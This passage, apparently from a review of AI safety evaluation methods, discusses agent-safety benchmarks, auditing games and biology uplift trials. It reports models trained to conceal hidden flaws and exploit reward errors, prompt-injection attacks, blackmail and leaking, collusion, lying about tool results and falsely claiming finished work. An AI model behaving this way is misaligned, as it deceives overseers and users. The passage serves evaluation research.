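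The result is less robust to missing data. Two models had no valid AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible scores for them. The partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but in the least favourable case its interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90. The result also depended on the number of jailbreak templates. With a single template, 11 of the 22 models refused every request, and this ceiling lowered the partial correlation to 0.50.

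Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text* and found that refusals in chat don't always carry over to tool use. They wrote matched chat and tool-use versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Simple programs, not an AI judge, checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, nearly the highest rate, but with tools it made unsafe calls on 54% of them, the highest rate. The rank correlation between refusing in chat and making unsafe calls was only 0.10, though five models are too few to estimate it well.

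Command R 7B made the fewest unsafe calls. It called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Gupta and colleagues attribute its low rate of unsafe calls partly to how rarely it uses tools.

### A good score for always answering "unsafe"

A model that calls every R-Judge record unsafe shows no understanding of safety, but it gets a fairly good score. R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

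F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe. A model that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe from unsafe records. o3-mini correctly identified 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was 0.702, barely higher than that from labelling every record unsafe.

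On R-Judge, F1 does not directly count the harmless records a model correctly recognises. Balanced accuracy does, and a model that gives every record the same label scores 0.5 on it, the same as guessing. The choice of metric also affects whether R-Judge looks redundant with measures of general capability. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with specificity, the share of harmless records correctly identified.

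A constant answer is the simplest baseline for a new test, and other agent benchmarks have equivalents. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect AgentHarm safety score, because failed attempts at harmful tasks count as safe. The highest score in the shared panel, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest GPQA score. On InjecAgent, the same model gave valid output in only 116 of 300 cases. It resisted 32% of the attacks in those 116 cases, but the figure for all 300 could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, depending on how the invalid cases are counted. Its AgentHarm score may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. Benchmark designers could check for this by also measuring whether the agent can do useful work, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 24 report safety alone.

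Lack of skill can also make a model look unsafe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning for robots and found that the rate of safe plans was roughly the product of two rates:

safe plans ≈ feasible plans × safety intention

Between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-405B, the rate of feasible plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while safety intention rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two rates gives a rate of safe plans that rose from about 0.2% to 27%, and nearly all of that gain came from better planning. Measuring the two rates separately controls for capability within the test itself, so the control doesn't depend on whether an outside capability index measures the right skills.

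### A trade-off that disappeared

The audit also shows that a small panel can mislead. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64 on the first seven models, but at 0.02 on 18 models. In the smaller panel, models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed more likely to do harm, but even if the seven models were independent, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about −0.94 to 0.22.

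Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven models from the 18. A quarter of these sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. R-Judge specificity also correlated with MMLU at 0.85 on their first nine models, but at 0.16 on 20. The correlation of 0.02 is unstable too, because leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to 0.39.

The benchmarks rank models differently, and random error in the choice of questions doesn't explain the differences. When Wang and colleagues split R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm each in half, the results implied a reliability of at least 0.96 for each full test. Yet scores on InjecAgent and AgentHarm correlated at −0.33, and scores on R-Judge and InjecAgent at 0.30.

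These reliability figures don't show how much scores change with the test set-up, because each model ran each benchmark only once. The change can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested whether models avoid echoing a user's opinion, with and without a scaffold that splits each question into parts. On the same questions, the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

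The lack of agreement that Li and colleagues found among four benchmarks is harder to interpret. They measured agreement across the 11 of their 12 models with complete results on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break legal, ethical or safety constraints to meet a performance target. Ten of these models resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks, and Grok 4.20 failed once, so InjecAgent barely separated the models. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 had unsafe scores between 0.04 and 0.20, and with 50 tasks each, the margins of error overlapped. Rankings with so many ties and near-ties can't agree much, even if the benchmarks measure the same thing.

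The AgentDojo results are also puzzling. Li and colleagues report that AgentDojo attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models resisted every attack in InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of vulnerability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, a predecessor of Opus 4.6, succeeded.

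Li and colleagues argue that the 100% rates reflect real vulnerability, because models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's simulated workspaces. But the rankings would also be similar if an error, such as reading the scale backwards, affected every workspace. Correcting a reversed scale would make Grok 4.20 the most vulnerable model on AgentDojo instead of the safest, and would turn the study's strongest correlation, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, positive. The results don't prove such an error, but someone should repeat the AgentDojo runs before treating these reversals as evidence that the benchmarks measure separate kinds of safety.

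### The developer's name as a baseline

Wang and colleagues tested whether capability predicts safety in a larger set of 41 models from 12 developers, using the knowledge, misalignment and jailbreak tests. Models with similar knowledge scores behaved very differently. Among three with nearly the same score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

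Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety rankings for knowledge and compared the seven developers that each had at least three models. Which developer made a model explained about 34% of the remaining variance in avoiding blackmail and leaking, and 57% in jailbreak safety. When they left out one developer at a time, the figures ranged from 27% to 39% and from 41% to 69%, respectively. These results describe 33 models and don't forecast results for new ones or establish why the developers differ.

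The developer's name may be a demanding baseline for AgentHarm. Among models with similar knowledge, it explained about as much of the variance in jailbreak safety as AgentHarm did (57% and 52%), and it costs nothing to obtain. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models. The two signals may also overlap. Mistral's three models had AgentHarm scores between 0.24 and 0.35, while Amazon's two scored 0.75 and 0.76. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether AgentHarm still predicts jailbreak safety after controlling for the developer. Without that, the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety doesn't show that AgentHarm would give a buyer much more information than the developer's name.

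Knowing the developer may also help predict which attacks will work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found in an earlier public competition that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. An attack that worked on one was likely to work on the other.

For some behaviours, knowing a model's developer is much less informative. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied AI agents that ran businesses and emailed each other. The share of misaligned emails, such as those that proposed collusion or made false claims, ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. The study concluded that the developer was not the main source of variation, because the rates differed so much between models from the same developer. Some models sent as few as 21 emails, so part of this spread is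 probably noise.

Knowing who developed a model may help predict its behaviour more for some developers than for others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how 25 language models reasoned in strategic games. On average, models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same one. Without Anthropic's models, the ratio fell to 1.0, so models from the same developer no longer reasoned more alike than models from different ones. Each of OpenAI's models was closer to another developer's average than to OpenAI's.

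These findings may be compatible. Most developers train models to resist jailbreaks, and a company that does this well for one model will probably do it well for the next. Fewer may train specifically against collusion between businesses, so one model's results are less useful for predicting its successor's. The baseline should therefore use the developer's record on the behaviour being tested, where one exists. For jailbreak safety, that could be the average score of the developer's earlier models. A company's first model has no such record, so a new test adds more information.

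### Other cheap signals and closer comparisons

Measurements from a model's ordinary use may also serve as baselines for a new safety evaluation. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on prompt injection during long tasks such as debugging and deploying software. The average rate of successful attacks ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. This rate had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 0.50 with the length of a model's runs when it was not under attack. Run length therefore accounted for about 25% of the variance in attack success, compared with 8% for MMLU-Pro.

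Within a single model, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between run length and attack success. Run length therefore seems to reflect some other difference between the models, rather than greater exposure to attacks during longer runs. A developer could still use run length as a baseline signal, since ordinary testing already provides it, but shortening the runs might not make a model safer.

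Comparing versions of one base model avoids many of these differences, because the versions share a developer and most of their training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, changed several kinds of misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's general ability, and a weaker model may give more wrong answers that graders mistake for deception or other misalignment. Capability loss explained only a small part of the variation in the behavioural changes, and almost none for sycophancy or discrimination. The content of the training also mattered, since models trained on material meant to induce misalignment changed more than models given comparable training on other material.

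## Experiments with planted flaws and with human participants

An experimenter who compares versions of one base model can also train a flaw into some of them. The experimenter then knows which models have the flaw and can count how many a test detects. To study dangerous capabilities, the experimenter can randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the model rather than from the kind of people who choose to use it.

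### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that exploited errors in how its training rewarded answers. They had trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, since the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. A team that has learned the answer also can't test a second tool on the same model.

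Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start from scratch any number of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by planting each of 14 flaws in four ways. One flaw makes the model agree with users who are wrong, and another gives it a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their flaw from conversations that showed it, and the other half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit its flaw, using one of two methods.

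The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its flaw. A run succeeded if another AI model judged any guess correct. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
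| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool raised the number of successful runs from about 318 to 520 out of 896. But the runs cover only 14 flaws, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 896 separate cases. The results also include the 12 models, out of 56, that the researchers used to develop their tools.

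Some tools made the agent worse at auditing. In a regression, an analyst with enough data can give an uninformative predictor a weight of zero, but an auditor may not know which evidence to ignore. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries almost never raised. The agent also neglected some tools, never using text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper model. The value of an auditing tool therefore depends partly on the auditor, and a more capable agent might benefit from tools that made this one worse.

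### Counting marginal detections

Comparing overall success rates can miss what a new tool adds. Petri did slightly worse than ordinary chat overall, but it found different flaws. When the flaw was deferring to users, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. When the flaw was withholding information from users who might harm animals, the agent succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it. The combined success rate for these two flaws was 61% with Petri and 60% without it.

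If an auditor runs the agent once each way and pools the guesses, the pair of runs misses the flaw only when both runs miss it. Assuming the runs are independent and the four models with each flaw are equally hard to audit, the probability of a miss is 47/64 × 23/64, or 26%, for deference and 4/64 × 27/64, or 3%, for animal welfare. Averaged over the two flaws, the pair finds the flaw about 85% of the time.

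But a second run of any kind would help. Two runs with ordinary chat would succeed about 73% of the time under the same assumptions, so Petri adds about 13 percentage points, rather than the 25 suggested by comparison with a single run. This is like comparing a new test with a longer version of the old one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two flaws because they illustrate the contrast, so the gain across all 14 is probably smaller.

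How much a new tool adds also depends on which tools the auditor already has. One planted flaw was scepticism towards laws on AI. On one version of the model with this flaw, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. Adding sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable features, raised this to 8. But the auditor found the same flaw in 15 of 16 runs using text completion with the helper model, so adding autoencoders to that method could yield at most one more success.

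Detections also mean little without false alarms. In AuditBench, wrong guesses cost the agent nothing as long as one of the ten is right. To measure false alarms, an experimenter needs models without the flaw, preferably ones that had the same amount of harmless training, and has to ask the auditor for a verdict on each. Suppose an auditor examines 100 flawed and 100 clean models, with these results:

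| | Flawed models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| The usual tools raise an alarm | 40 | 5 |
| Only the new tool raises an alarm | 20 | 12 |
| Neither raises an alarm | 40 | 83 |

The new tool flags 20 of the 60 flawed models that the usual tools missed (33%) and 12 of the 95 clean models that they passed (13%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is about 2.6. A coin toss would flag about 30 of the 60 flawed models, but its ratio would be 1 because it would flag clean models at the same rate. An alarm from the new tool adds information only if the ratio differs from 1 among the models that the usual tools passed.

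If only 5% of real models had the flaw, 1,000 models would include 50 flawed and 950 clean ones. The new tool would add 10 correct alarms and 114 false ones, so about one in 12 of its extra alarms would be right. The auditor should also check whether the usual tools could catch the same 60 flawed models if they raised alarms more readily. If they could do so with 17 false alarms or fewer, the new tool would be unnecessary.

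### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted flaws may not apply to flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, which may make the flaw easier to find than one that emerges diffusely. But their models were also trained to conceal their flaws, and a model with a natural flaw may lack such training, so it isn't clear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find. False alarms are also hard to count, because Llama had quirks of its own before any were planted, and an auditor who correctly reported one would be marked wrong.

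When choosing between tools, the detection rate on planted flaws matters less than whether the tools that do best on them also do best on natural flaws. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that they do, because its results changed with the method of planting. Text completion with the helper model succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned their flaw from documents. Its overall rate of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned theirs from conversations. This tool makes a model continue raw text, so it may do well on the first two groups partly because they learned their flaw from raw text.

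On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training in concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. A developer doesn't know which group its own model resembles, so a tool that added detections in all four groups would be a safer choice than one whose higher average came from two of them.

### Novices in a laboratory

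For dangerous-capability evaluations, the matching experiment measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available tools. The largest such trial in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Of 153 participants with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to have internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

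The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. On cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Participants with models also reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps at higher rates. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

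These results look modest compared with the models' benchmark scores. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), that was better than 94% of expert virologists.

Part of the gap may come from what the benchmark leaves out. Experts wrote its questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

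The trial is also less conclusive than the headline suggests, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The results rule out that 15-point gain, but they don't rule out the 2.25-fold increase the forecast implied, which is inside the trial's interval for the core tasks (0.24 to 2.62). The forecasters also overestimated the internet group's success rate, so part of their mistake was about novices, not AI.

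People who could already see high benchmark scores still learned something from the trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's predictions.

### Other trials, and what counts as success

Uplift looks much larger when the task is to answer questions or write a plan. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with models of the same generation as in the laboratory trial. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet, while experts scored 22.2%. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that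 figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, or roughly 3.4 times.

This outcome is too similar to the benchmarks to validate them. If a model can answer VCT questions, a person who copies its answers will do well on VCT. Even so, the novices often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, models scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. So a model's own score doesn't reliably predict how well its users do, even on the same questions.

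The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured something in between, writing laboratory protocols. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described them as "almost five times more likely" to do so, which is a stronger claim. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 34% success rate with a model. If 40% had succeeded, it would mean 76%, which is less than double. Transformer also reports that novices in AISI's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, so the laboratory evidence isn't all negative.

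*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial by a team at Amazon, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The trial divided non-experts into three groups. One planned an attack with a model, one planned without it, and one first planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, and did so across the domains, but the model produced a confirmed, material improvement only in the radiological domain. By the study's own standard, a developer who relied on the quality of the instructions would have raised false alarms in the other three.

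There is less published evidence from human trials in cybersecurity. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) lists a Meta study in which 62 employees attempted a hacking challenge with and without a model. That study found no significant effect. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one IT professional who was new to hacking contests and used an AI agent. It suggests that the agent helped with strategy early on, but a study of one person can't show how much of the result was due to the agent. Human trials may also miss a growing part of the cyber threat, since some models can now carry out long attacks with little human help.

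### Why one trial cannot rank benchmarks

VCT may still predict which models provide more uplift, despite the laboratory trial's result, because a benchmark can overstate uplift for every model and still rank the models correctly. To find out whether higher scores go with more uplift, researchers need to measure uplift for each of several models.

Hong and colleagues report a single figure for all their models combined, because participants could switch freely between them. They also chose models that scored high on VCT and two other kinds of biology test, which narrowed the range of scores. Zhang and colleagues also let participants choose among models, so if the people who used the strongest model did best, it might be because better-informed people picked it.

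Some developers have measured uplift for individual models. In trials that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people without a model, compared with 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 times for the older Sonnet 3.7. In a later virology trial, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, people averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also scored higher on the VCT, 57.4% against 48.3%.

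These results suggest that stronger models help people more, but they can't show that VCT predicts uplift better than a general capability index or the release date would, since newer models tend to score higher on both VCT and the index. A regression on two benchmarks and a constant will fit three models perfectly, even if neither benchmark predicts uplift. Adding results from other trials introduces differences in participants and tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift of 2.1, compared with 1.5 for that model in the later trial.

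### A trial with several models

A better design would randomly assign each participant to one of several models with different benchmark scores. The analysis would use the equation

yᵢⱼ = α + β₁bⱼ + β₂tⱼ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is the result of participant i with model j, bⱼ is the model's baseline score (such as a capability index) and tⱼ is its score on the new benchmark. The term vⱼ covers real differences in helpfulness that neither score explains, and eᵢⱼ covers the participant's own skill and luck. If β₂ is zero, the new benchmark adds nothing to a linear forecast of uplift.

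With k models and n participants per model, the standard error of β₂ is approximately

√[(τ² + σ²/n) / (k s²(1 − r²))]

Here τ and σ are the standard deviations of v and e, s is the standard deviation of the new scores, and r is their correlation with the baseline scores across the chosen models. Adding participants per model reduces only the σ²/n term, while adding models reduces the whole expression. The table assumes σ = 1, τ = 0.2, s = 1 and r = 0.6.

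| Models | Participants per model | Total participants | Standard error of β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 80 | 640 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 20 | 640 | 0.07 |

A trial the size of the laboratory study would therefore do better with eight or 16 models than with four, though each model's uplift would be less certain. The choice of models matters at least as much as the number. With eight models and 160 people, the standard error is 0.24 if the two scores correlate at 0.9 and 0.11 if they don't correlate at all. Researchers should look for models, including older and weaker ones, on which the rival benchmarks disagree, instead of testing only the most capable ones.

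The comparison of benchmarks doesn't need a group without AI, because subtracting the same control result from every model leaves β₂ unchanged. Measuring uplift still requires that group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone, to see whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its answers. They express uplift as the ratio of results with and without the model, but this ratio is unstable when few people succeed. In the laboratory trial, one fewer success in the internet group would have moved it from 0.79 to 0.99. Counting the intermediate steps each person completes would give a more stable measure.

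Random assignment makes the groups of people comparable, but the models still differ in more than their VCT scores. A model with a high score may also explain things more clearly. Researchers could instead plant the difference, as in the auditing studies, by removing different amounts of virology knowledge from several copies of one model. The copies would differ on VCT but hardly at all on a general index, so any difference in uplift would come from the removed knowledge or from side effects of removing it.

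Participants shouldn't change models partway through, because skills they learned from a strong model would stay with them when they moved to a weak one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also advises researchers to fix the version of each model and to check whether the control group uses AI secretly. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The models weren't fixed, though, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added while the trial was running.

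### Cost and age

Uplift is closer to actual harm than a score on a question set, and it reflects the user's difficulties as well as the model's knowledge. It may also separate models that a benchmark no longer can. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the five leading models scored within one question of each other on a set of 100 questions about work with human pathogens.

The evaluation group METR (2026) estimates that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, compared with $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The trial is expensive mainly because researchers can't rerun it cheaply on the next model. It also took a four-person team more than a year. However, most of the costs are fixed, and METR says adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, which favours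 the design with several models.

A trial can also show how a model helps or misleads people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, recommends observing participants directly while they work to learn how uplift occurs and how different people use a model. It finds no objective way to set the best size for such a study, but argues that a larger one is more likely to capture important interactions, all else being equal. Observation can explain a failure, such as a novice trusting a wrong DNA sequence, but it can't estimate β₂ on its own.

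A trial's result also becomes outdated quickly. VCT scores rose from 43.8% for o3 to 57.4% for Mythos Preview in about a year. Anthropic has since judged that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That judgement concerns a stronger model and different users, so it doesn't contradict the trial of novices, but it shows that a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about current models. People may also get better at using AI, which would raise uplift even from an unchanged model.

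The relation between benchmark scores and uplift may hold for longer than any single uplift figure. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating this relation from past trials, using it to predict new models' uplift from their benchmark scores, and running another human trial when the predicted uplift crosses a danger threshold. METR suggests running trials about every six months to check the benchmarks, while developers keep running the benchmarks on each model in between. This approach depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after release. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them if a trial six months later finds high uplift.

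## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked against production traffic

A developer whose chatbot already has many users can measure how often its models misbehave in ordinary use, which laboratory trials cannot do. OpenAI forecasts this rate for a new model by replaying old conversations with it before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with production traffic, meaning users' real conversations with the released model. The paper also compares the method with two forecasts that OpenAI could make with fewer resources.

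### Replaying old conversations

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is public, the same graders check a sample of its real replies.

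Eleven of the categories are disallowed content: harassment, hate, extremism, violence, violent wrongdoing, non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, help with self-harm, reinforcing delusions, and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine concern the model's honesty and conduct. They include inventing facts, hiding uncertainty, lying about tool results, claiming to have finished work it hasn't, and asking for needless confirmation. One, called calculator hacking, is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

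Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover some of the settings where misuse could do the most damage.

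The outcome is also a count of graders' flags, not of harm. A grader that misses half of all harassment will do so both before and after release, so a forecast can predict the flags accurately even if the flags measure the behaviour poorly.

### Two cheaper forecasts

OpenAI's system cards already report an evaluation called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor did, the evaluation predicts a higher rate after release. To turn failures into a rate, Williams and colleagues fitted an equation for each category:

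log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

Only three earlier models were available for fitting the line. A line has two adjustable parameters, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for checking how well it fits.

The other competing forecast, the previous-rate baseline, is that each misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. It needs no new testing. It always predicts no change, so it can't predict the direction of one, but its predicted rates may be hard to improve on if successive models behave alike.

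### A registered forecast and its corrections

On 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and the tests they would use. They expected simulation to score better than both other methods on the logarithmic score, averaged over categories. To test each difference, they reversed its sign in every possible combination of categories and counted how often the resulting average was at least as far in simulation's favour as the observed average.

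After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, leaving the categories and tests unchanged. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the second set of forecasts without knowing the outcomes, although part of that set postdates the release.

They then found two mistakes, and correcting each one made a rival method stronger. One was in the code for the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other was in the previous-rate baseline, where they had copied the previous rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

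| Version of the analysis | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Simulation never significantly outperformed the previous rate. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts appeared only with the revised forecasts and became marginal after the correction. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. They deserve credit for making two corrections that went against their own method.

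### Better on direction than on rates

Simulation did best at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. For the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, three successive releases give 27 changes in rate. In 13 of them, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these 13, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine.

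A developer can't use the figure of 12 out of 13 directly, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. But the developer does know which changes the simulation predicts will be large. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of them. Challenging Prompts got the direction right in six of the same 12. Simulation therefore still predicted direction better than Challenging Prompts when the cases were chosen by a rule that OpenAI could have applied in advance.

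OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for its forecasts of misbehaviour rates. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are always hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the actual rates at 0.88, and the previous model's rates correlate almost as well, at 0.87.

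For GPT-5.4, simulation had a better logarithmic score than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Three categories largely determined the average. Simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools, for which it predicted a rate of 198 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2.

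The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast would have led OpenAI to expect a drop of more than 80%, but the rate tripled.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rate better than GPT-5.2's actual rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. This split partly follows from grouping categories by how much the rate changed, because a forecast of no change is off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less than that in the second. Simulation does less well when categories are selected by its forecasts instead. In eight categories, it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's actual rate. The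 rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, and GPT-5.2's rate was closer than simulation's forecast to the actual result in four.

### From accuracy to added information

All of these comparisons test only which forecast is more accurate, so they don't show whether the less accurate forecast would add anything to the more accurate one. Williams and colleagues did not run an encompassing test, but their published results for each category are detailed enough for a rough one.

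The first step is to count how often the two methods were right about the same changes.

| | All 27 changes | 13 large changes | 14 small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 14 | 7 | 7 |
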